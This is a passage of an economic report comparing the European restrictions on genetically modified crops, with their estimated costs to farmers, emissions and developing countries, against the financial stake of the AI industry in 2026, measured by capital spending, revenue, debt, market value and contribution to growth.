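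Demand for electricity is growing again, partly because of AI. *A Strategy for Financing the Nuclear Future*, published by the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that favours nuclear power, reports that American consumption is rising after nearly two decades of little or no growth. It forecasts that demand will grow by more than 50% by 2050, largely because of data centres. Technology companies have started to pay for nuclear power directly. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner closed in 2019 and now plans to restart.

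In May 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months and set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the present level. The same month, Belgium's parliament repealed a law requiring the country to give up nuclear power, and Taiwan closed its last reactor. Germany, unlike Belgium, has shut all its reactors, and their owners have begun to dismantle them.

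A government can lift a restriction in months, but building a reactor takes much longer. Construction of Vogtle 3 began in 2013, and it started producing power in 2023. At that pace, a large reactor started in 2026 would open in the mid-2030s. Restarting a closed reactor is faster, but only a few closed reactors are still intact.

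## European restrictions on genetically modified crops

Most of Europe never let a genetically modified (GM) crop industry start, while farmers in the Americas adopted GM crops within a few years. Brookes (2026) estimates in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* that farmers worldwide harvested about 205 million hectares of GM crops in 2024. That is about twice the arable land of the European Union (EU). EU farmers plant GM crops on roughly 0.1% of their arable land.

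### What the crops do

Conventional breeders cross related plants and select among the offspring. Genetic modification, in its original form, inserts a gene from another species, often a bacterium. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes them produce a protein that kills certain pests, so farmers spray less insecticide. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so farmers can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Brookes estimates that 58% of the GM crops harvested in 2024 had both traits, 34% had only herbicide tolerance and 8% had only insect resistance. The main GM crops are soybeans, maize, cotton and canola (a type of oilseed rape), and GM varieties made up almost half the world's planted area of these four crops.

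### How Europe kept them out

American GM soybeans began arriving in Europe in 1996. That March, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that BSE, a fatal cattle disease, had probably spread to people through beef. GM crops had nothing to do with BSE, but many Europeans no longer trusted regulators about food. Environmental groups campaigned against the shipments, activists tore up test plots, and Green parties joined the governments of France and Germany.

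Companies needed approval to sell a GM crop in the EU, and national governments voted on each application. The last approval of the 1990s came in October 1998. After that, too few governments would vote in favour, though no law had stopped the process. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products.

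An EU directive in 2001 required a more thorough assessment of environmental risks, limited each approval to ten years and made companies monitor their crops after sale. Two regulations in 2003 required labels on food and feed made from GM crops, except for accidental traces of up to 0.9%, and required each firm in the supply chain to record where GM material came from and where it went. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label.

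Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a sweet maize for import, but almost none of the later approvals allowed farmers to grow the crops in Europe. The EU's food safety agency assesses each crop, and national governments then vote. They usually fail to reach a majority for or against, which leaves the decision to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission has generally approved imports and avoided deciding on cultivation.

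From 1998, British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and large food manufacturers and retailers elsewhere in Europe followed. A shop that stocked one labelled GM product risked a campaign against its whole brand and stood to earn very little from the product. The 2003 labelling rules therefore had much the same effect as a ban, although shops could legally sell GM food.

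The United States, Canada and Argentina, which exported GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that six EU countries had banned approved products without an adequate risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe. The ruling changed little, because the EU had already begun approving imports again, and the WTO could authorise retaliatory tariffs but could not make European farmers plant the crops or shops sell them.

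A 2015 directive let each country ban cultivation on its own territory even when EU regulators had judged a crop safe. According to *Assessing the potential economic benefits to farmers from various GM crops becoming* (Jones, McFarlane and colleagues, 2017), the directive was meant to stop governments from blocking approvals for other countries by letting them keep their own fields GM-free. Seventeen countries banned cultivation outright, but the expected approvals did not come.

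European farmers can still grow one GM crop, a Bt maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt. In 2014 Spanish farmers planted 131,537 hectares of it and Portuguese farmers 8,542, while farmers in three other countries planted very little. The area has since fallen. The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year for animal feed, mostly from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where almost all soybeans are GM. Europeans therefore eat a great deal of meat from animals fed GM crops.

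### Why the industry lost

The first GM crops mainly benefited the farmers who grew them. An American farmer with herbicide-tolerant soybeans spent less on weed control, but a European shopper saw no difference in soybean oil or its price. With nothing to gain, shoppers had little reason to accept even a small risk. They did gain from one early product, a purée of GM tomatoes that two British supermarket chains sold from 1996. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well until the controversy of 1998 and 1999. This suggests that many shoppers had no firm objection to GM food when it saved them money.

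European farmers also had less at stake than their competitors. The EU spent roughly €55 billion a year on agriculture around 2011, much of it in payments to farmers that did not depend on what they grew. Tariffs protected some of their markets too. A farmer with such support still gains from lower costs, but is less likely to go bankrupt without them. Organic farmers and many small farmers opposed GM crops, so politicians did not face a united farm lobby demanding approval.

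Another explanation, given by the economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman in *Explaining Europe's Resistance to Agricultural Biotechnology* (2004), is that European chemical companies had less reason than American companies to fight for approval of GM crops, and some reason to be content with delay. The European companies were strong in pesticides, while American companies, especially Monsanto, led in GM seeds. Crops that made their own insecticide would take sales from the European companies, and crops that tolerated Monsanto's glyphosate would let farmers use it instead of the more specialised weedkillers those companies sold.

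The wish to protect pesticide sales explains the industry's weak lobbying for GM crops better than it explains the public's hostility to them. European companies were also developing GM crops, including the British tomatoes, and their trade associations argued for approval. The argument doesn't require any company to have campaigned for a ban, since firms with pesticide sales to protect could have lobbied less for approval than they otherwise would have. The protests would probably have started anyway, because the people who tore up crops and boycotted shops were not acting for the pesticide industry.

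### Evidence from farmers who grew the crops

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) provides the most widely cited estimate of the effects of GM crops on farms. It pools the results of 147 studies, published since 1995, that compared GM soybeans, maize or cotton with unmodified varieties, using farm surveys or field trials anywhere in the world. It calculates the average percentage difference for each outcome.

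| Outcome | All GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22% | +25% | +9% |
| Pesticide quantity | −37% | −42% | +2%* |
| Pesticide cost | −39% | −43% | −25% |
| Total production cost | +3%* | +5% | −7%* |
| Farmer profit | +68% | +69% | +64%* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Yields rose because insects and weeds destroyed less of the crop, not because the added genes made the plants grow larger. Profit here means revenue minus the costs that vary with the crop, such as seed and chemicals, so when margins are thin, a modest gain in yield can produce a much larger percentage gain in profit. Suppose a farmer sells a crop for €100 and spends €70 on growing it, keeping €30. If the harvest grows by 22% and the cost by 3%, the farmer sells the crop for €122, spends €72 and keeps €50, two-thirds more than before.

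Averages for the world overstate what European farmers could expect. Klümper and Qaim ran a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors, to find out why results varied. Yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries, where farmers lose more of their crops to pests. Gains were also 12 points higher in studies from peer-reviewed journals than in other publications. From their coefficients one can work out the predicted gain in a rich country, based on simple comparisons in farm surveys without industry funding:

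| | Studies in journals | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Insect-resistant crops | 18% | 6% |
| Herbicide-tolerant crops | 12% | 0% |

How much a rich-country farmer gains therefore depends heavily on which studies one believes. Klümper and Qaim trust journal articles more, because the other publications include campaign groups' reports, not all of which meet scientific standards. Journals might be more likely to publish studies with striking results, but some journal articles in the sample reported lower yields, and adding conference papers raised the average gain. Klümper and Qaim found no significant effect of industry funding on reported yields, but their test could only identify funding that the studies disclosed.

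Critics also compare whole countries. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign in national statistics that GM crops had sped up the growth of American maize, cotton and soybean yields, which were already rising. Maize yields in western Europe have also broadly kept pace with those in North America. These comparisons make it unlikely that Europe gave up a very large harvest, but they do not rule out gains on individual farms, because the weather, the land under cultivation and conventional breeding also changed. *Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate* reports that the same National Academies review found that the crops had reduced insect damage and insecticide use and had raised farmers' margins.

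### What European farmers gave up

*The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income* (Park, McFarlane and colleagues, 2011) estimates that European farmers would have earned an extra €443 million to €929 million a year if they had grown GM crops wherever pests or weeds made them worth their extra cost. The estimate covers insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant varieties of maize, cotton, soybeans, oilseed rape and sugar beet that had already succeeded commercially elsewhere. Most of the gain would have come from lower spending on inputs.

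The loss was about 0.1% to 0.3% of EU farm output, which was worth roughly €350 billion a year at the time. It was 0.004% to 0.008% of EU GDP, then roughly €12 trillion, or one or two euros a year for each of the EU's roughly 500 million people. NASA spends a similar amount per American each year on the threat from asteroids.

Brookes estimates that GM crops raised farm incomes worldwide by an average of $106 a hectare. At that rate, and at about $1.40 to the euro, Park and colleagues' range corresponds to 6 million to 12 million hectares, or 6% to 12% of the EU's arable land, which is plausible for crops that suit only some of the continent. This is only a rough check, because the average combines very different countries and Brookes, a consultant who has published such estimates since 2005, uses many of the same kinds of farm studies as Park and colleagues.

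The seed companies lost even less. Brookes calculates that farmers in rich countries earned an extra $3.47 for each additional dollar they spent on GM seed. If that held in Europe, the companies missed extra sales of about €130 million to €270 million a year. That was little to gain in the face of public hostility, especially for a firm that also sold pesticides. Worldwide, Brookes puts the extra farm income from GM crops at $384.9 billion from 1996 to 2024. That is only about $13 billion a year, or less than 0.02% of average world output between 2008 and 2017.

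Park and colleagues estimated farmers' gains and did not count environmental effects or benefits to consumers. If every farmer had adopted the crops, lower prices might have passed part of the gain on to shoppers. The estimate also left out the cost of the buffers that European farmers would have had to keep between GM crops and their neighbours' unmodified crops. A buffer takes up a larger share of a small field, so this requirement would have reduced the gain most on small farms, and in some places could have cancelled it.

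Europe avoided part of the loss by importing GM soybeans. Farmers in North and South America produced more of them at lower cost, which also made animal feed cheaper for European livestock farmers. If the Americas had adopted Europe's policy, Europeans would have paid more for meat. Brookes estimates that without GM technology, the world would have needed 25.5 million more hectares of farmland in 2024 to produce the same amount of soybeans, maize, cotton and canola.

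The hardest loss to estimate is research that companies never did. Jones and colleagues write that private investment in GM crops moved out of the EU and that some companies withdrew applications. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012. Companies had little reason to design crops for European soils and pests that farmers would not be allowed to plant, so few such crops exist to measure.

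Jones and colleagues tried to value crops that might reach the market by 2025. They asked experts to estimate the crops' effects on yields, costs and prices, then showed them the group's average answers and let them revise their own. Of the 212 people invited, 26 gave usable answers. Company employees were more likely to reply than academics or officials, which may have made the estimates more optimistic. Only seven people changed their answers in the second round, so it did little to narrow the disagreement.

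### Emissions

Park and colleagues left out the effect on greenhouse gas emissions. In *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation* (2022), Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated that if the EU had adopted GM varieties of five major crops as widely as other countries had, emissions would be lower by 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, equal to 7.5% of the emissions from EU farming in 2017. Most of the reduction would come from clearing less land. With higher yields, Europe would import less or export more, so farmers elsewhere would not need to clear as much forest and grassland, which releases carbon.

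At an illustrative price of €50 a tonne, the avoided emissions would be worth about €1.7 billion a year, two to four times Park and colleagues' estimate of farmers' losses. Together, the two amounts come to roughly 0.02% of EU GDP. As with nuclear power, most of the benefit would go to people who had no part in the decision and no way to pay the farmers for it.

The two estimates do not fit together well, because Park and colleagues expected European farmers to gain mostly from cheaper inputs, while the emissions estimate depends on higher yields. If GM crops cut costs without producing much more food, they would free little land and save much less carbon. It is also uncertain how much land farmers elsewhere would have left uncleared, because lower food prices lead people to eat more, including more meat. The emissions estimate is not independent support for the larger yield gains, since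 Qaim co-wrote both it and the meta-analysis, and his two co-authors on the estimate worked for the Breakthrough Institute, which favours technological solutions to environmental problems.

### Weeds, seed companies and the premium for unmodified food

Critics argue that the gains from GM crops shrink over time because pests and weeds adapt. If a farmer sprays only glyphosate every year, the few weeds that survive produce most of the next generation. Brookes counts 62 weed species worldwide that now resist glyphosate. Farmers have responded by adding other weedkillers, and Brookes reports that weed control on herbicide-tolerant crops has generally cost more in the past ten years than in the early 2000s.

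Brookes nevertheless argues that GM crops have not made the overall problem of resistant weeds worse. More species resist some of the weedkillers that conventional farmers use than resist glyphosate, including 176 that resist one common group, and scientists in the United States have confirmed new cases of resistance more slowly since 2005. But the critics asked specifically about glyphosate, the product that made these crops so cheap to manage. Resistance to it can grow quickly even while resistance to all weedkillers grows more slowly. Brookes himself writes that the way farmers used glyphosate with the early crops helped resistant weeds to take over.

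Brookes' better argument is that farmers keep buying the seed, and would probably stop if it no longer paid. That is good evidence that the crops still benefit growers, but weaker evidence of how much, since unmodified varieties may have improved less where most breeders concentrated on GM ones. His income figures also extend older studies to years that nobody studied, which he acknowledges could make them too high or too low.

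Another complaint is that patented GM seed makes farmers dependent on a few large companies. After mergers between 2015 and 2020, four companies sold roughly half of the world's commercial seed. If they use this position to raise prices, part of the farmers' gain goes to shareholders. That is mostly a transfer, but it can also slow the development of new varieties. Strict regulation may have made concentration worse, because a large company can pay for years of safety studies more easily than a small breeder can.

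Some European producers earn money from the absence of GM crops, as DuPont hoped to do from the replacement of CFCs. Organic farmers and makers of food labelled "GM-free" can charge more than ordinary producers, and in Austria both groups supported a 2026 lawsuit against looser rules. Consumers are partly paying them for something they want, and if shoppers value unmodified food, the restriction gives them a benefit that estimates of farm income leave out. But a reliable label would give shoppers the same choice without stopping other farmers from planting GM crops, if the two kinds of crop stay separate.

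European rules have put most of the cost of keeping GM and non-GM crops separate on anyone who grows a GM crop. If governments drop those rules, organic farmers have to pay for tests and buffers themselves. Barbara Riegler, who chairs the organic farmers' association BIO AUSTRIA, in effect argues that how costly this is depends largely on the law (2026). Estimates that treat the restrictions simply as a loss to farmers leave out organic farmers, whose costs the restrictions reduce.

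### Africa and Golden Rice

Europe's policy may have cost poorer countries more than it cost Europe. African and Asian governments feared that European buyers would refuse their food exports if they allowed GM crops, and many copied European approval rules. The economist Kym Anderson argued that strict regulation in the EU and elsewhere was seriously limiting the crops' potential to raise farmers' incomes and improve food. Biofortified's *Developing countries would not gain if they imposed bans on GM crop* (2010) summarises his finding that import bans in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would cost those countries far more than they gained from better access to European markets.

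Justus Wesseler, Richard Smart, Jennifer Thomson and David Zilberman estimated the harm from delays in approving genetically modified crops in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2017). One of the crops was a cowpea, an important source of protein in West Africa, that resists a caterpillar called the pod borer. They estimated that each year of delay in approving it would cost Nigeria $33 million to $46 million through smaller harvests and cause between 100 and 3,000 deaths through malnutrition. By their estimates, Kenya could also have saved 440 to 4,000 lives by adopting insect-resistant maize in 2006, and Uganda 500 to 5,500 by adopting a disease-resistant banana in 2007.

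The ranges are wide because it is uncertain whether the extra food would have reached the people who needed it. The calculations also assume that the crops were ready, that farmers would have received the seed, and that it would have performed as well as in trials. Nigeria approved the cowpea in 2019.

It is unclear how much of the delay Europe caused. Nigerians eat cowpeas at home and sell few to Europe, so fear of losing European customers is a weak reason to delay that crop. Laws modelled on European ones, European campaign groups and a lack of trained regulators probably mattered more. South Africa has grown GM maize since the 1990s while exporting food to Europe, which suggests that other governments could have chosen differently.

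The best-known case is Golden Rice, which Swiss and German scientists modified to contain beta-carotene, a compound the body converts to vitamin A. They published their result in 2000. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills large numbers of young children in countries where families eat little besides rice. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Wesseler and Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade by not introducing Golden Rice.

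The same paper is often cited for a cost of $199 million a year. Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that India's delay made sense only if officials expected approval to bring at least this much in additional costs each year, so the figure does not measure what India lost. They were asking why a government would delay a crop with such clear benefits, and their model includes the value of waiting for more information when a government is unsure about an irreversible step. They took the figure as a measure of the opponents' influence.

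If each year of life is valued at India's income per person in the middle of that decade, roughly $1,000, the 140,000 years lost annually come to $140 million, or around 0.01% of Indian GDP. Valuing lives by income makes the estimated cost of restraint low wherever the people it harms are poor.

Wesseler and Zilberman probably overestimated the loss, because they assumed that Golden Rice was available soon after 2000. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and scientists did not publish a much improved one until 2005. Later, breeders found that one version yielded less than ordinary rice, and they had to start again with another. Activists slowed the work and strict approval rules made it more expensive, but these technical problems also caused part of the delay. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024 after farmers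 and environmental groups sued.

### New rules for gene-edited plants

Since the EU wrote its laws, scientists have developed more precise ways to change plants. In the most common one, CRISPR, a strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a chosen place in the plant's DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell makes a small change when it repairs the cut. Breeders can do this without adding a gene from another species, so the plant may be indistinguishable from one that mutated naturally. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM laws applied to such plants, so they had to go through the same slow approval process.

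The European Commission proposed looser rules for gene-edited plants in July 2023. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments reached a deal on 4 December 2025, and the governments endorsed it on 19 December, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*. Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, and gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules until then.

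The regulation divides gene-edited plants into two groups. Once regulators verify that a plant has only a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding, it will face roughly the same rules as conventional plants. Its seed bags must carry a label, but food made from it need not. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the GM laws, and countries may still ban their cultivation, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). CommentCaMarche's *Ces OGM nouvelle génération seront bientôt dans nos champs et nos assiettes* (2026) puts the dividing line at 20 modifications. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

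Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify for the lighter treatment, however small the genetic change. Nearly all the GM crops farmers now grow have at least one of these two traits, and Park and colleagues counted no others. The reform will therefore recover almost none of the €443 million to €929 million a year they estimated. Any gains must come from other crops, such as low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize, which companies outside the EU already sell or have nearly finished developing.

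The reform leaves out animals and microorganisms, according to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti's *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2026). Some supporters also wanted it to cover older GM crops. Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators should treat both gene-edited and older GM crops like conventionally bred plants, because scientists have found no new kinds of risk in either. The European seed industry mostly wanted certainty, and its association, Euroseeds, had urged members of Parliament not to amend the compromise text, since that might have delayed it, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU Parliament's environmental committee backs trilogue deal on New Genomic Techniques*.

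Patents were among the most disputed points. Companies will be able to patent gene-edited plants, except for traits that already occur in nature. Small breeders fear that a few large firms will control the market, as they do in older GM seed. The regulation requires companies to declare their patents when they apply for the lighter treatment. It also sets up a voluntary code on fair licensing and orders the Commission to study the effects.

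Slovakia has asked the EU's highest court to annul the regulation, and a group of German organic breeders and others has brought a case in the lower court, according to the campaign group GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Eight GM-free food companies and four farming associations are behind a suit described in taz's *Agrarverbände klagen gegen Gentechnikverordnung der EU*. They say that counting DNA changes is unscientific because a small change can greatly alter a plant. They also expect pollen from gene-edited crops to spread into their own, which could make them lose contracts and certification. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, the association of Austria's GM-free food industry, urged the Austrian government to join the Slovak case in *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) and called for reliable ways to detect and trace the plants before 2028.

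## The size of the AI industry's stake

Europe's restrictions on GM crops cost the seed companies perhaps €270 million of sales a year at most. The AI industry has far more to lose, but the amount depends on the measure used. Market value gives the largest and least stable figure. One AI company's spending is often another's revenue, so adding the measures together would count the same dollars several times.

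### Spending

Capital expenditure (capex) is what a company spends on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for much of the AI industry's capex. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the four companies' 2026 capex forecasts, in billions of dollars, as they changed during the year.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
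| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The October total is about 0.6% of world output, or $2 billion a day. The companies had already spent more than $515 billion of it by the end of September. Microsoft lowered its forecast because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, so the cut is not a sign of doubt about AI.

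These totals include data centres abroad and some things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The investment bank Goldman Sachs instead estimates spending in the United States on AI-related hardware and intellectual property. It forecasts that this spending will pass $900 billion a year by the end of 2026 and reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, nearly 4% of American GDP, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Both figures are annualised, meaning that they are the pace of spending at that moment extended over twelve months.

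Spending for the full year is lower because the pace climbs during the year. NDTV Profit's *AI Investment Eyed At $1 Trillion In 2026* (2026) reported that in August Goldman forecast American AI investment of $581 billion for 2026, or 1.8% of GDP, rising to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. Goldman's November forecast must be higher or broader than its August one, since $900 billion is already about 2.8% of GDP. Earlier investment booms in technologies used across the economy typically peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP, so AI spending is large but not unprecedented.

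### Revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading companies that mainly develop AI models, sell much less than the industry invests. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. By 31 October its annualised revenue was $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of the year, according to unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI declined to comment, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports. The two companies' combined annualised revenue was about $131 billion, equal to 0.4% of American GDP, although some of their customers are abroad.

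Their profits are harder to judge. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of its financing agreements, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Most of these agreements were convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss. Without these changes, the loss was about $10 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out some costs, of $1.6 billion for the first half of the year.

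The chip designer Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. At that pace, its data-centre sales are about $430 billion a year, more than three times the combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI. Analysts expected Nvidia to make a profit of $239 billion on revenue of $410 billion in its financial year ending in January, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*.

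Most of Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' capital spending. If Anthropic spends a dollar of its revenue on renting computing power and the cloud company spends that dollar on Nvidia chips, it counts as revenue for all three companies. A restraint that stopped Anthropic from earning the dollar could cost each company a dollar in revenue, but customers would lose only one dollar's worth of services.

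### Market value

A company's market value is the total price of its shares, and it depends on the profits investors expect for many years ahead. According to NDTV, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 93% and added nearly $33 trillion in market value between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and September 2026. Twenty companies, most of them closely tied to AI, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the rise, and Nvidia alone for about 16%.

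Three-quarters of $33 trillion is roughly $24 trillion, or about three-quarters of a year's American GDP. That overstates the value that depends on AI, because several of these companies also earn a great deal from advertising, shopping or software, and would keep that income under any AI restraint. But it leaves out companies outside the index, including private ones such as OpenAI, which is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new investment.

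Profits have grown as well as prices. Nineteen companies tied to AI accounted for more than half of the $320 billion rise in the index's profits after 2022. But those profits depend partly on other companies continuing to buy chips and build data centres, so they are not independent evidence that the spending will pay off.

### Debt and purchase commitments

In its October 2026 report on financial stability, the IMF examined 14 deals made between AI companies since 2023. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026) puts the totals at about $300 billion of equity (money paid for ownership stakes), $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments (promises to buy services or chips). These figures measure different things, so adding them together would not give a meaningful total.

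The IMF was concerned about circular financing. For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which promises to buy $40 billion of computing power from it over several years. The cloud company can then tell its own investors to expect $40 billion in sales, and it may borrow to build the data centres. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses its $10 billion stake and the expected sales but still has the debt. The IMF found that a handful of companies accounted for most of the commitments.

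Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, eleven times its annualised revenue, with about $70 billion due within a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have committed almost $2.4 trillion to things like leases and energy, most of it related to AI. If a restraint stopped the companies from using the capacity, they would still owe part of this money unless their contracts allowed them to withdraw.

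The bank Barclays puts AI-related credit at about $680 billion, or 2% of American GDP, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Has Delivered 'Zero Payoff' Outside Big Tech* (2026). The largest data-centre companies used to pay for investment out of their own earnings. They now issue 10% of investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe), up from under 1% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. In their latest quarter, Oracle and the four companies in the capex table spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Microsoft was the only one of the five whose operations generated enough to cover its spending.

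### How much AI adds to American growth

Estimates of AI's contribution to American growth run from about 0.2 percentage points to more than half of all growth. Much of the difference comes from the treatment of imports. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending by households, companies and governments, plus exports, then subtracting imports, because the spending totals include things that other countries made.

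If an American company pays a Taiwanese firm $100 for servers and American builders $25 to install them, investment rises by $125 and imports by $100, so GDP rises by $25. Subtracting imports only removes foreign production from the investment figure. It does not mean that the servers made the United States poorer.

Now suppose an American firm designed the chips and sold the servers for $100, after paying a Taiwanese factory $30 to make them. Investment still rises by $125, but imports rise by only $30, so GDP rises by $95. If statisticians treat the chips as parts of another product, leaving the $100 out of investment, but still subtract the $30 import, they will record a $5 fall in GDP ($25 − $30), although the country has produced $95 more.

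CNA reports two Goldman forecasts for 2027 because Goldman thinks that official statistics undercount investment in computer chips and that the United States imports most of its computing equipment.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Addition to US growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman | 2027 | AI investment without semiconductors | 0.2 |
| Goldman | 2027 | AI investment with semiconductors | 0.6 |
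| Bloomberg Economics | Year to September 2026 | AI-related investment | About 1, half of all growth |
| Goldman | Year to October 2026 | Extra consumer spending by people whose AI shares rose | 0.25 |

The last row estimates the wealth effect, which is the extra spending by people who feel richer. Lichtenberg (2026) reported this estimate in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. Adding it to Bloomberg's figure brings AI's share to about 60% of growth, but the two estimates come from different organisations and may not be compatible.

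Bloomberg's estimate is easiest to reach without subtracting all imports. Goldman forecasts that the pace of AI spending will rise by about $500 billion during 2027, or 1.5% of GDP, but add only 0.2 to 0.6 points to growth. Part of that gap exists because one figure compares year-ends and the other probably compares whole years, but most of it must be imported equipment. The lower estimates are therefore a better guide to what the American economy would lose directly if AI investment stopped growing. Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the chips, would lose part of the rest.

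Growth also depends on how much spending increases, whatever its level. If AI investment stayed at $1.4 trillion throughout 2028, it would add nothing to growth that year, even though it would still be around 4% of GDP. Goldman expects the boost to growth to peak in early 2027 while spending keeps rising, according to finanzen.ch's *KI-Investitionen wachsen langsamer* (2026).

AI investment also takes resources from other uses. Electricians who wire data centres cannot work elsewhere at the same time, just as programmers could not do other work while they fixed the Y2K bug. Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, partly blames AI-related borrowing for a rise in long-term interest rates, which he expects to take a total of 0.6% off GDP in developed economies if it lasts. This estimate cannot simply be subtracted from AI's contribution to American growth, because it covers other countries too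 and government deficits also contributed to the rise in rates.

### The autumn sell-off

Chip shares fell in the summer, but Nvidia recovered and closed at a record high in October. Late that month the four largest data-centre builders lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their quarterly results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about half a trillion dollars. Investors had noticed that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, while a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over.

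The Democrats made strong gains in the midterm elections in early November, and investors worried about tighter regulation of data centres. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4%. A week later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after the disclosure of personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Worry about circular financing added to the fall. By 1 December Nvidia's shares had recovered slightly but were still about 34% below their October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

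The S&P 500 stood at 4,080 when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It closed at about 7,302 on 4 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026), so its gain since the release had shrunk from 93% in September to 79%. If the dollar gain shrank in proportion, about $5 trillion of the $33 trillion was lost.

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's worth changed just as quickly. In early October prospective buyers thought a fair value might be as much as $2 trillion, but after the fall on 5 November they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. Anthropic sold shares on 18 November at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options and similar rights. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, briefly fell below $83 the following week, and reached $110.76 on 1 December.

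The industry's sales and spending plans changed much less. Nvidia's revenue rose 20% from one quarter to the next, and on 17 November it forecast $130 billion for the following quarter. Goldman published its $1.4 trillion forecast six days after the Nasdaq fell 6.4%. But a lasting fall in share prices would eventually reduce investment, because companies could raise less money by selling shares. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

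### AI beside the industries that societies curbed

The table compares AI with the earlier industries at about the time governments or markets turned against them. The shares are of GDP for the country or region and year listed.

| Industry | Date | What was at stake | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, United States | 1987 | Producers' yearly sales | At most $1.2 billion | 0.02% |
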